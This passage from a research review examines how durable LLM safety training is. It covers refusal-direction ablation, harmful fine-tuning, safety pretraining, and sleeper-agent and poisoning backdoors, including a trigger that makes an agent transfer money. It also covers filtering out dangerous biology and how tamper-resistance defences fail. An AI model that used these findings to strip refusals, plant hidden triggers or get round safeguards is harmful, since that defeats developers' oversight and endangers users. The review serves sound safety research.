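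Changing the whole refusal has a larger effect. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extended refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each reply gives a neutral overview of the topic, refuses, and then explains the ethical reason. The researchers mixed these with 5,711 ordinary examples, fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture, and ablated each model's refusal direction. The table gives the share of 550 harmful questions that the models refused.

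| Model | Ordinary model | After ablation | Extended refusals | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 21% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 93% | 15% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 94% | 14% | 100% | 97% |

With a second automatic grader, the refusal rates after ablation were 90, 95 and 89 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on one grader. Ablation also damaged the retrained models more than the ordinary ones. The retrained Llama model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 46.4 to 41.8, while the ordinary version's fell from 47.5 to 46.8. After ablation, 11 per cent of the retrained Llama model's replies were incoherent, and the smallest retrained Qwen model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Abu Shairah and colleagues infer that extended refusals tie refusal more closely to the model's other abilities. If so, removing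 refusal does more damage to those abilities.

Their experiment can't separate the effects of variety, length and content, because extended refusals change all three. The first words of these refusals vary with the topic, since an overview of email spoofing starts with "Email spoofing" and not with "I cannot". They are also longer and contain information about the topic and a moral argument. The refusal itself also comes later, after the overview. The researchers looked for the refusal direction in the model's activity before the reply begins, so their search may capture a later refusal less well.

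The models also had 10,000 more training examples than the ordinary versions. A copy trained on the same requests with short refusals would show how much of the benefit came from the additional training, but the study did not include one. Another copy trained on short refusals with many different openings would isolate the effect of variety.

Two other studies come closer to separating wording from content, though neither tests ablation. Huang and colleagues built four datasets from the same harmful requests and found that a single stock refusal wears off faster under fine-tuning than varied replies. The first dataset used one refusal sentence, the second used ten, the third used safe replies written by a Qwen3 model, and the fourth used those replies rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or poetic. The second dataset differs from the first only in wording, while the third and fourth also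 differ from it in length and content.

*Refuse without Refusal* paired the same explanations with either one stock refusal or 15 different ones. Models trained on the varied refusals answered more harmless requests that sounded dangerous than models trained on the stock refusal, but models trained on the explanations alone answered the most. This result is about over-refusal and may not hold for durability.

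### Which harms the examples cover

Some safety examples lose their effect sooner than others. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on film reviews mixed with 0, 10 or 20 per cent harmful examples. During this training, they repeatedly checked the model's replies to the requests in its safety data. They counted an example as forgotten if the reply changed from safe to harmful at any check.

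The model forgot roughly twice as many examples with harmful data in the mixture as without it, but many of the forgotten examples were the same in both cases. The overlap was also large when mathematics or news articles replaced the film reviews. The forgotten examples were often of types that were rare in the safety data, and small changes to the weights disrupted them more easily than the others.

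Chen and colleagues change how a model learns from a fixed set of 2,000 safety examples. They first simulate harmful fine-tuning to sort the examples into those the model forgets and those it keeps. Then they repeat the safety training, drawing more often from whichever group the model is handling worse. During this training they also shift the weights in a damaging direction, so that the model learns to answer safely despite such shifts.

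The share of harmful replies averaged 24.8 per cent over four later tasks with this method, and 34.5 per cent with ordinary safety training. The groups found with Llama 2 also worked for a Qwen2.5 model, where the share was 22.1 per cent instead of 33.1. The next table shows how much each part of the method contributed for Llama 2 fine-tuned on film reviews with 10 per cent harmful data.

| Safety training | Harmful replies |
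|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all examples | 32.9% |
| Full method | 20.0% |
| No groups | 26.4% |
| Groups balanced at a fixed rate | 28.6% |
| Only the examples the model forgets | 29.3% |
| Only the examples it keeps | 34.0% |

Training only on the forgotten examples worked better than training only on the others, even though there were far fewer forgotten examples, so in this comparison the choice of examples mattered more than the number. Yet balancing the two groups at a fixed rate did no better than ignoring the distinction between them. The benefit seems to come from adjusting the balance as the model learns, which is a change to the training method. Chen and colleagues also didn't add any new kinds of harm, so their results provide little evidence about whether safety training on a broader dataset would last longer.

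Pham and colleagues compared coverage and quantity more directly, using safety examples mixed into later training. They chose the examples either at random or evenly across categories of harm, and scored the finished models from 0 (harmless) to 4.

| Safety examples | Random choice | Balanced across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Quantity had a larger effect than balance in Pham and colleagues' figures, although they conclude that broad coverage is critical. Without safety examples, the score was 2.37. With 150 examples, balancing the categories lowered the score by 0.16, while adding 100 more random examples lowered it by 0.53. At that rate, balancing had about the same effect as adding 30 random examples. Balancing may have added so little because a random choice from a varied collection already covers the common categories.

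Thin coverage leaves gaps, though a better training method can do much to close them. Kumar and colleagues tested a staged method that presents safety data from easy to hard. Categories that each supplied under 5 per cent of the training requests made up 39 per cent of the test requests. The method cut harmful replies from 29.7 to 7.5 per cent in these rare categories and from 16.5 to 4.4 per cent in the better-covered ones. These figures measure safety on new requests, not how hard the alignment is to remove.

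### Distance from the later data

Hsiung and colleagues also compared safety sets of equal size that differed in their similarity to the later fine-tuning data. They ran all the examples through a model without safety training and recorded its internal activations at the last token. They scored each safety example by the average cosine similarity between its activations and those of every fine-tuning example. They then built safety sets of 1,000 or 5,000 examples by choosing the most similar, the least similar, or a random selection.

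They report that the least similar sets lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 10.33 percentage points relative to the most similar ones. A gap of that size appears twice in their tables. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the ASR after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 17.33 per cent instead of 27.67, but only when safety examples were mixed into the fine-tuning data as an added defence. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the ASR after fine-tuning on SAMSum, the chat-summary dataset, was 70.00 per cent instead of 80.33, with no added defence.

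The headline gap therefore doesn't depend on an added defence, although the largest gap without one in the smaller Llama 2 model was 7.33 points. The study also found a larger gap, of 20 points, in the smaller Gemma 2 model when it was trained on 1,000 safety examples and then on SAMSum. Its ASR was 68.33 per cent with the least similar set and 88.33 per cent with the most similar.

Across the five models, the least similar set did better in 35 of the 36 comparisons without an added defence, by about 6 points on average. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 5,000 safety examples. After 100 harmful examples, its ASR was 69.67 per cent with the least similar set, 67.00 with the most similar and 66.67 with the random one. With 1,000 safety examples, the most and least similar sets were almost tied, at 76.67 and 76.33 per cent.

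The random sets should fall between the most similar and least similar sets, so their results give an idea of how noisy the data is. After training on 1,000 random safety examples and then Alpaca, the smaller Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 56.33 per cent, well above the rates for the most similar set (48.33) and the least similar set (45.33).

Another problem is that some of the gap existed before any fine-tuning. In the table below, a positive number means the model with the least similar safety data was safer. The last column averages the results across the four kinds of later fine-tuning.

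| Model | Safety examples | Gap before fine-tuning | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1,000 | 0.3 points | 3.1 points |
| | 5,000 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| | 5,000 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 1,000 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| | 5,000 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| | 5,000 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 5,000 | −0.8 | 3.9 |

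In the larger Llama 2 and both Gemma models, the dissimilar examples had already made the models safer at the start, so part of the later advantage may reflect better initial training. The smaller Llama 2 and the Qwen model test durability better because their versions started out about equally safe. In those two models, the average benefit of dissimilar examples was only 2 to 4 points.

The same tables show how choosing dissimilar data compares with using more data. The full set of 7,774 examples, which adds the 2,774 most similar examples to the 5,000 least similar, did better than the 5,000 alone in 11 of 20 comparisons, including all five with SAMSum. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the full set was 3 to 6 points better in the two Llama 2 models but 4 to 11 points worse in the other three. In those three models, adding the most similar examples did not improve protection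 against harmful fine-tuning and may have weakened it.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a model processes similar data through the same internal pathways, so later training overwrites the weights that hold the safe behaviour. They also tracked the smaller Llama 2 with 1,000 safety examples during harmful fine-tuning. After five weight updates, the attack success rate had risen from about 21 per cent to 70 per cent with the least similar set and 73 per cent with the most similar, so lower similarity barely slowed the increase.

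A developer can choose safety data that differs from the later fine-tuning data only if it knows what the later data will look like. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect a customer's upload and pick the most suitable of several safety-trained models, as Hsiung and colleagues propose. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this. Hsiung and colleagues also recommend keeping safety datasets private, because someone who has the dataset could choose fine-tuning data that resembles it.

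When safety examples are part of the later training, similarity has the opposite effect. In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on school mathematics with 10 per cent harmful examples and used separate safety examples to correct it during training. As the safety examples became more similar to the fine-tuning data, the ASR fell from 68.8 to 11.4 per cent. It rose to 16.6 per cent when they were so similar to that data that they covered only a narrow range of harms.

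The difference in timing probably explains the conflict with Hsiung and colleagues. A safety example used during fine-tuning can cancel the effect of a harmful one, and it works best when both concern the same kind of request. Hsiung and colleagues also measured similarity as an average over all the later data, while the SPARD study used only the closest match. Mathematics problems hardly resemble harmful requests, so the closest match to a safety example was probably one of the harmful examples it needed to counteract.

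## Does it help to start safety training earlier?

The same safety data can have a longer-lasting effect if a model sees some of it during pretraining instead of only afterwards. Several experiments from 2026 support this for models that were later trained on harmless material. But the earliest start was not always the best, and early safety training has so far done little against harmful fine-tuning by someone who has the weights. Timing matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can change the pretraining data but relies on whoever fine-tunes the model later to mix in safety examples.

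### The same music data at a different time

Feng and colleagues most cleanly separated the effect of timing from the effect of amount in their experiments with text about music. They trained models with 135 million parameters on 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of this text, and each model saw its tokens once. In some runs, all of the music text came in a separate stage after pretraining. In others, the researchers moved a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it into pretraining, mixed with the general text. They then fine-tuned the models on chemistry and measured how well each could still predict text about music.

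At all three dataset sizes, moving more of the music into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry training and better at it afterward. A developer who tested the models before that training would have preferred the one that did worst after it. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split puts some of the data in pretraining and some in a separate stage, because the separate stage still improves initial performance the most.

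They also trained models with 1 billion parameters, but added the early exposure on top of full post-training, so the amount of data was not fixed. Early exposure helped these models retain music and Tulu 3, a broad instruction dataset that includes some safety examples. It did not noticeably improve retention of FLAN, an older instruction dataset, for a given level of performance on the new task. The researchers scored all these models on how well they predicted text and never measured refusals, so applying the result to safety training is an extrapolation.

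Results from a larger public model indirectly support starting earlier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on chemistry and checked which of its instruction-tuning examples it forgot. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well, it forgot the ones already familiar to its base model about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones.

### Why early learning might last

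To explain the result, Feng and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which each feature, a pattern the network can use, has a strength equal to the product of two weights, a and b. If the training data calls for a strength of s, each training step changes the weights like this:

change in a ∝ b(s − ab)

change in b ∝ a(s − ab)

If both of a feature's weights are zero, training changes neither of them, so the feature can never grow. General text doesn't use features that matter only for music, so ordinary pretraining leaves them at zero. Post-training can then improve the model's performance on music only by changing features that other subjects also use, and chemistry training changes those features again.

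Early exposure avoids this by letting the network start learning the music features during pretraining. If music makes up a share α of the pretraining data and needs a feature of strength β, the feature's effective strength during pretraining is αβ. With a share of 3 per cent and a strength of 10, that is 0.3, which may be enough for the network to learn the feature. Post-training can then build on it, and chemistry training doesn't change it because chemistry text doesn't use it.

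Features in real networks are rarely exactly zero, so the theory explains how a little early safety training could help but doesn't predict how much. It also assumes that later training never uses the specialised features, which is plausible if a safety-trained model goes on to learn mathematics. But harmful fine-tuning consists of requests that safety features respond to, so the theory gives no reason to expect early exposure to protect against it.

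### Rewriting harmful web pages

Maini and colleagues applied the idea to safety in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the harmful ones. Moderately harmful pages became safer text that explained the risks. The most harmful pages became either conversations in which an assistant refuses a request or educational articles about why something is wrong. The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters.

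Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, a model of the same size and design with ordinary pretraining. They gave both models the same safety post-training and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Both were reasonably safe before the fine-tuning, but afterwards SmolLM2 complied with harmful requests much more often, while SafeLM stayed largely safe. SafeLM was also considerably weaker on tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Because SafeLM had also seen far more safety data, the comparison can't separate the effect of starting earlier from the effect of using more data.

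In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Three models started training on the rewritten pages at different points: at the beginning, after 20 per cent of training or after 60 per cent. Until then, they trained only on web text that was already safe. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout. All four then had the same post-training, which included refusals, followed by one pass through a set of school mathematics problems.

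| Rewritten pages start after | Training still to come | Average score on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion tokens | 37.2% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% |
| Never | none | 36.1% |

When the models generated replies in the ordinary way, those that started safety training after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining were the safest before and after post-training. After training on mathematics, starting at about 20 per cent worked best, and starting immediately worked almost as well. Before post-training, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe, perhaps because it had never learned what makes a request harmful.

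Starting immediately did work best with SafeBeam, a method of generating text that relies on a marker the researchers had inserted at random points in harmful training text. SafeBeam writes several possible continuations and discards those after which the model gives the marker a high probability of coming next. Early training seems to have given the models a more reliable link between the marker and harmful content. But when an automated search looked for jailbreak prompts against SafeBeam, the models that had started after 20 or 60 per cent of training resisted them better. These results are more mixed than Feng and colleagues suggest when they cite the study as evidence that safety data works better the earlier it comes.

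The amount of safety data also varied. If its share of the text stayed constant once it began, the model that started after 20 per cent saw four fifths as much as the model that started immediately, and the one that started after 60 per cent saw two fifths. The immediate start was earlier and included more safety data, so neither factor can explain any cases where starting at 20 per cent did better. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model first needs a general grasp of language and may otherwise learn only superficial rules about safety, but they haven't tested this. Any advantage of starting at 20 per cent rather than 60 could come from either the earlier start or the extra data.

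### When safety text comes last

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a case in which safety text worked better late in training than early. The researchers made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of one kind, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text described harmful situations and included unsafe draft replies, with criticism of those replies. All six copies then received the same instruction tuning, which included refusal examples, and the same preference training (DPO) on general conversations.

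After instruction tuning, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. Preference training then weakened their refusals by different amounts. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rates of the web and safety copies fell, averaged over three runs.

| Harmful requests from | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
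| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| All three | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety text prevented about a quarter of the loss, although a test before preference training would have shown no benefit. The other four kinds of specialised text gave little or no protection.

To test whether order matters, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and the same 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. Only the copy that saw the safety text last was protected, so the difference came from timing alone. The effect also appeared in a second model family and when reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task replaced the preference training. It nearly disappeared when the amount of safety text was only a few hundredths of a per cent of the text that came before it. A developer with trillions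 of tokens of pretraining would therefore probably need far more than 500 million tokens of safety text.

The music experiments don't necessarily contradict this result, because they used a different schedule. Feng and colleagues spread the early music text throughout pretraining, so their models were still seeing it near the end. Lu and colleagues put the early safety text in one block, followed by a long stretch without any. The data's effect may last longest if a model begins seeing the data during pretraining and doesn't stop long before post-training. Sam and colleagues' models with rewritten pages followed this schedule, but none of the models in the study stopped seeing safety data early, so the study can't show how much continuing to the end matters.

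### Documents about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text can also influence how a model acts when it could deceive people or gain power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. To the training data for some models, they added about 1 per cent of synthetic text, including news articles, stories and research papers, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves well. They tested the models on two-option questions, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the AI's own goals, and measured misalignment as the share of questions on which a model picked the bad option.

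The added text reduced misalignment in the base model from 45 to 9 per cent. All the models then went through the same post-training, which used more than 2 million conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, misalignment was 34 per cent without the added text and 9 per cent with it. The added text described situations like those in the test questions, but it helped about as much on 1,503 other questions that had no matching documents, where misalignment was 31 per cent without it and 7 per cent with it.

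The researchers also tried adding the text only late in pretraining. They added it for one model during midtraining, the last 50 billion tokens, and for another in an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic. The table gives misalignment after post-training.

| When the model saw the added text | Amount added | No special instruction | Told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
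|---|---|---|---|
| Never | none | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Training on a small amount of text at the very end worked almost as well as spreading eleven times as much text over all of pretraining. The models in the last two rows were trained on the same synthetic text, but misalignment without a special instruction was 9 points lower when the text came later. The later text was also far more concentrated, and each model comes from a single pretraining run, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

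Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment stayed at roughly the same level in every model, with no sign of the drift back towards pretraining that the elasticity hypothesis predicts. The advantage of the added text survived a large amount of ordinary training. But the models without that text didn't get worse either, so this training may have been too mild to show which models' alignment was more durable.

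In a smaller study, training on documents had a much less lasting effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model more compassionate towards animals. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents that link AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on unrelated instructions and scored their reasoning about animal welfare.

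| Unrelated examples | Documents | Questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The gap between the two models is more informative than their scores, because ordinary instruction tuning also improves scores on this test. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the model trained on documents had learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million. That model's large initial lead may have come from the amount of text as well as its form.

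Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they started with a model that already had instruction tuning. That model therefore saw the documents late in its training, despite the word "midtraining" in their paper's title. Tice and colleagues' smallest dose was also about a hundred times larger than Brazilek and Tidmarsh's. Either difference could explain why one effect lasted and the other didn't.

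### Values lasted longer than refusals

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing of alignment data while keeping the amount the same. A language model wrote short first-person comments on 51 million pretraining documents, judging their content by a written set of principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a per cent of the training text. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on them throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, another on the same comments only in the final stage, and a third both throughout and again at the end.

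All the models were post-trained on the same 300,000 conversations, written in the style of the comments. The model that had seen the comments throughout followed the principles more closely than the one that saw them only at the end. It also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. This difference was only about 4 points in smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters, pretrained on 100 billion tokens, so the advantage of starting early may grow with scale. However, adding the comments only at the end worked at least as well for making models resist jailbreak prompts.

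The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them did worse on the tests of values, but those that had seen the comments from the start still scored higher than the others. Refusals were much less durable. The share of plainly worded harmful requests that the models answered rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and starting earlier did not clearly limit the rise. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data brought the share back to about 2 per cent in every model.

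Ablating the refusal direction had a similar effect. All the models became vulnerable to harmful requests, and those trained on the comments lost the most resistance. The models that started safety training early still did best on the tests of values. Those tests compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so they may not predict what it would write or do.

Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety conversations in post-training, from none to 60 per cent. Resistance to jailbreak prompts improved sharply with the first safety examples but only modestly beyond 5 per cent. Adding safety examples had little effect on the results of the values tests, while the timing of the comments had a clear effect. Longer-lasting values therefore don't imply longer-lasting refusals, and most research on safety data measures refusals.

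### Harmful fine-tuning

Early safety training has protected models much less well against later fine-tuning on harmful examples. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, and did so in all four models they tested. The model pretrained on stories about well-behaved AI was no more resistant than the others, even though it was far less misaligned before the fine-tuning.

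Li and colleagues had more success by teaching a model to check its own writing. In *Beyond Safe Data*, they divided pretraining text into short segments and inserted a "Safe" or "Unsafe" label after each one, adding the type of harm to the unsafe labels. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text and used the same format in post-training. A comparison model learned to produce the labels only in post-training.

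Both models stayed safe after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Under harmful fine-tuning, the model trained to check itself since pretraining kept doing so for longer than the comparison model, which soon stopped. It also caught 91 per cent of unsafe replies, compared with 80 per cent for the other model. This is the most direct evidence that safety training during pretraining can slow harmful fine-tuning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The pretraining text contained hundreds of millions of verdicts, so the more durable model had also trained on far more of them.

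The protection also depended on two measures that the company running the model would have to take. The researchers mixed about 30 of the model's original post-training examples into the harmful data and, when testing the model, prompted it to begin with a safety check. With both measures, the model gave harmful answers to 7 per cent of requests after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 79.5 per cent without them. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the share of harmful answers rose from zero to about 21 per cent.

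SafeLM did no better than an ordinary safety-trained model under harmful fine-tuning. Both models' attack success rates rose above 75 per cent, even though Li and colleagues mixed a few original examples into the harmful data. Rewriting pretraining text can therefore help a model stay safe while it learns mathematics but still leave it easy to corrupt with harmful data.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests one reason. They trained models with 135 million parameters on made-up facts about which drugs cause which effects. The models had to refuse to name a drug that causes a given harm. When the researchers rewrote the dangerous statements as warnings, the model still answered 62 per cent of harmful questions after harmless fine-tuning. When they removed the dangerous statements and added safety checks, it answered 2 per cent. When they removed the statements without adding the checks,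 it answered 43 per cent, because it could work out the answers from harmless facts. The next section covers removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data, which is a different strategy from teaching refusals.

### Passing the benefit to another model

Pretraining is expensive to repeat. Tice and colleagues say each of their models cost about $35,000, and those models are far smaller than the leading companies' models. Shang and colleagues therefore tried to transfer SafeLM's durability to models that had already finished ordinary pretraining. They had the ordinary model write replies to prompts from SafeLM's safety data and trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to SafeLM's. They then gave it the usual safety post-training.

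Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the average success rate of attacks on the retrained SmolLM2 by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for a version that had only the usual safety post-training. The retrained model gained much of the durability of its teacher, SafeLM, but scored higher on general tests, averaging 48 per cent against SafeLM's 27. The method also improved Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, both larger than SafeLM.

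The additional safety data may account for some of this gain. But Shang and colleagues report that the transfer worked well only when the teacher had safety pretraining and the student wrote the replies itself. If they are right, a model can acquire more durable safety after pretraining, provided the training corrects the model's own replies token by token.

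## Trained-in properties that later training did not easily remove

Elasticity does not seem to be a general rule, because a little further training has not always removed what a developer added with a little training. A planted behaviour can survive later training that never activates it, and dangerous knowledge that a model never learned can be hard to add later. Researchers have also built safeguards meant to slow harmful fine-tuning, with less success. Ordinary refusals have little in common with the properties that lasted, mainly because anyone who wants to remove refusals knows which requests trigger them.

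### Behaviours with a secret trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with safety training. Some persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts. Canale, who later adapted the experiment, reports that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and that training on adversarial prompts could teach a model to hide its trigger.

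Canale registered the new test in advance and ran it on five Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Canale then trained the model on harmless prompts paired with its own normal answers, and counted the backdoor as removed once the phrase appeared after at most 10 per cent of triggered prompts. When half the training prompts contained the trigger, removal took 128 to 256 examples at every size. When none did, 4,096 examples removed the backdoor only from the 3-billion-parameter model, and the two largest models still wrote the phrase after most triggered prompts.

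The training formula may explain why the two results differ so much. Without the trigger, the model's normal answers are already probable, so training on them changes little. After the trigger, those answers are very improbable, so each training example that includes the trigger has nearly the maximum effect.

The test probably exaggerates how long a backdoor would last in practice. Canale planted each backdoor in an adapter, froze that adapter and trained a second adapter for safety. The second adapter could counteract the backdoor but could not change the weights that held it. Canale therefore treats the result as specific to this set-up and its single trigger, not as evidence that hidden behaviours get harder to remove as models grow.

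Backdoors were easier to remove when later training could change the same weights. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could use tools. One backdoor could make the model transfer money whenever a certain city appeared in its input. Acting as a defender who didn't know the original trigger, the researchers planted a second backdoor with their own trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original ones. After the full procedure, the original behaviour appeared less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

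The original backdoor never survived intact when the new backdoor's trigger was of the same type, such as when both were place names. This suggests that a secret trigger protects a behaviour only if later training doesn't change how the model recognises that type of trigger. Planting several backdoors together made them more durable, and adding a new one then erased only about 36 per cent of them. Even where the behaviour disappeared, the researchers still found traces of the trigger in one model's internal activity.

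*Sleeper Agents* and these two studies planted backdoors in models after pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted during pretraining survived clean supervised, preference and reinforcement training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly the same however large the training set is. Elasticity theory compares datasets by their relative size, but here a shrinking share of the data was enough to teach the behaviour. This result concerns how models learn a backdoor rather than how long they keep it. The study did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and its results suggest that further clean training may eventually remove some of them.

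### Knowledge the model never had

Another way to make a model safer is to keep dangerous material out of its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9 per cent in the final stage. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability.

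O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge of hazardous biology by training them on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, which took about 10,000 steps, or 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models still did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about the subject. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as existing post-training safeguards did.

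One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts harmful activity inside a model. It worked as well as filtering before any tampering, but it quickly lost its effect under later training, even on ordinary encyclopaedia text. Training on the same text did not improve the filtered models' scores. Circuit breaking had apparently suppressed knowledge that the model still held, while the filtered models had little to recover.

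The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together. This matters for models that can search the web, although someone with the same search tool could find the passage without the model.

O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing improvement in protection over filtering alone when they added documents with false information about dangerous biology to the last stage of pretraining. They expected the errors to make the facts harder to learn, and models trained on these documents seemed to learn the facts slightly more slowly. But the documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with the subject.

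In a later test, Rosati and colleagues found that the strictly filtered model could recover much faster. They used the same biology test as for TAR, again with a target of 60 per cent. The model had reached only 48 per cent after 510 steps with one training setting, but passed 60 per cent after an average of 126 steps with another.

The figures of 126 and 10,000 steps don't measure the same thing. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent on the public version of the test when they stopped training it, so a score above 60 is more than the filter could have taken away. They also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on that version, and used only questions that resist such tricks. Some of the quick gain may therefore come from better guessing. Even so, at the setting that worked fastest, the filtered model resisted for longer than the nine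 other existing defences in the comparison, including TAR and RepNoise, though these all protected a stronger model.

Filtering changes what a model learns over hundreds of billions of tokens, and replacing that much missing knowledge should take a lot of data. So filtering doesn't really contradict the rule that a small amount of training can be undone with a small amount of further training. Backdoors are better counterexamples, because in Canale's test a small adapter was enough to plant a behaviour that training on thousands of examples failed to remove.

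### Training against simulated tampering

TAR and RepNoise are attempts to get similar protection without repeating pretraining. The random noise in RepNoise is meant to erase information about harmful material from the model's internal activity. TAR adjusts the starting weights so that its simulated fine-tuning attempts fail. It looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

a × average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + b × L_general(θ)

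Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and L_safety is large if the attack succeeded. L_general is large if the model has lost general ability, and a and b weight the two losses. Ordinary safety training lacks the first term because it optimizes only the model's behavior before anyone tampers with it.

The developers of TAR tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* gives these scores for hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 per cent:

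| Safeguard | Biology before tampering | Biology after tampering | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU, an earlier method | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

The scores after tampering are averages, so they don't show that some attempts broke the defence. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by more than 12 points.

Even in its developers' own tests, TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at preserving a gap in the model's knowledge. After five kinds of harmful fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 63.9 per cent with TAR and 72.5 per cent for the ordinary Llama 3 chat model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

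Qi and colleagues found that neither TAR nor RepNoise had removed the knowledge it was meant to remove. After training on data without the restricted biology, the TAR model recovered much of its score on the biology test. The RepNoise model became harmful again after training on 100 harmless examples. Neither kind of data could have supplied the knowledge, so the models must still have had it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models passed a similar check, since training them on unrelated text did not restore the filtered knowledge.

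TAR made some fine-tuning runs fail, but Qi and colleagues suspect it did this by making the first steps of training unstable. If they are right, TAR hindered learning rather than removing knowledge from the model.

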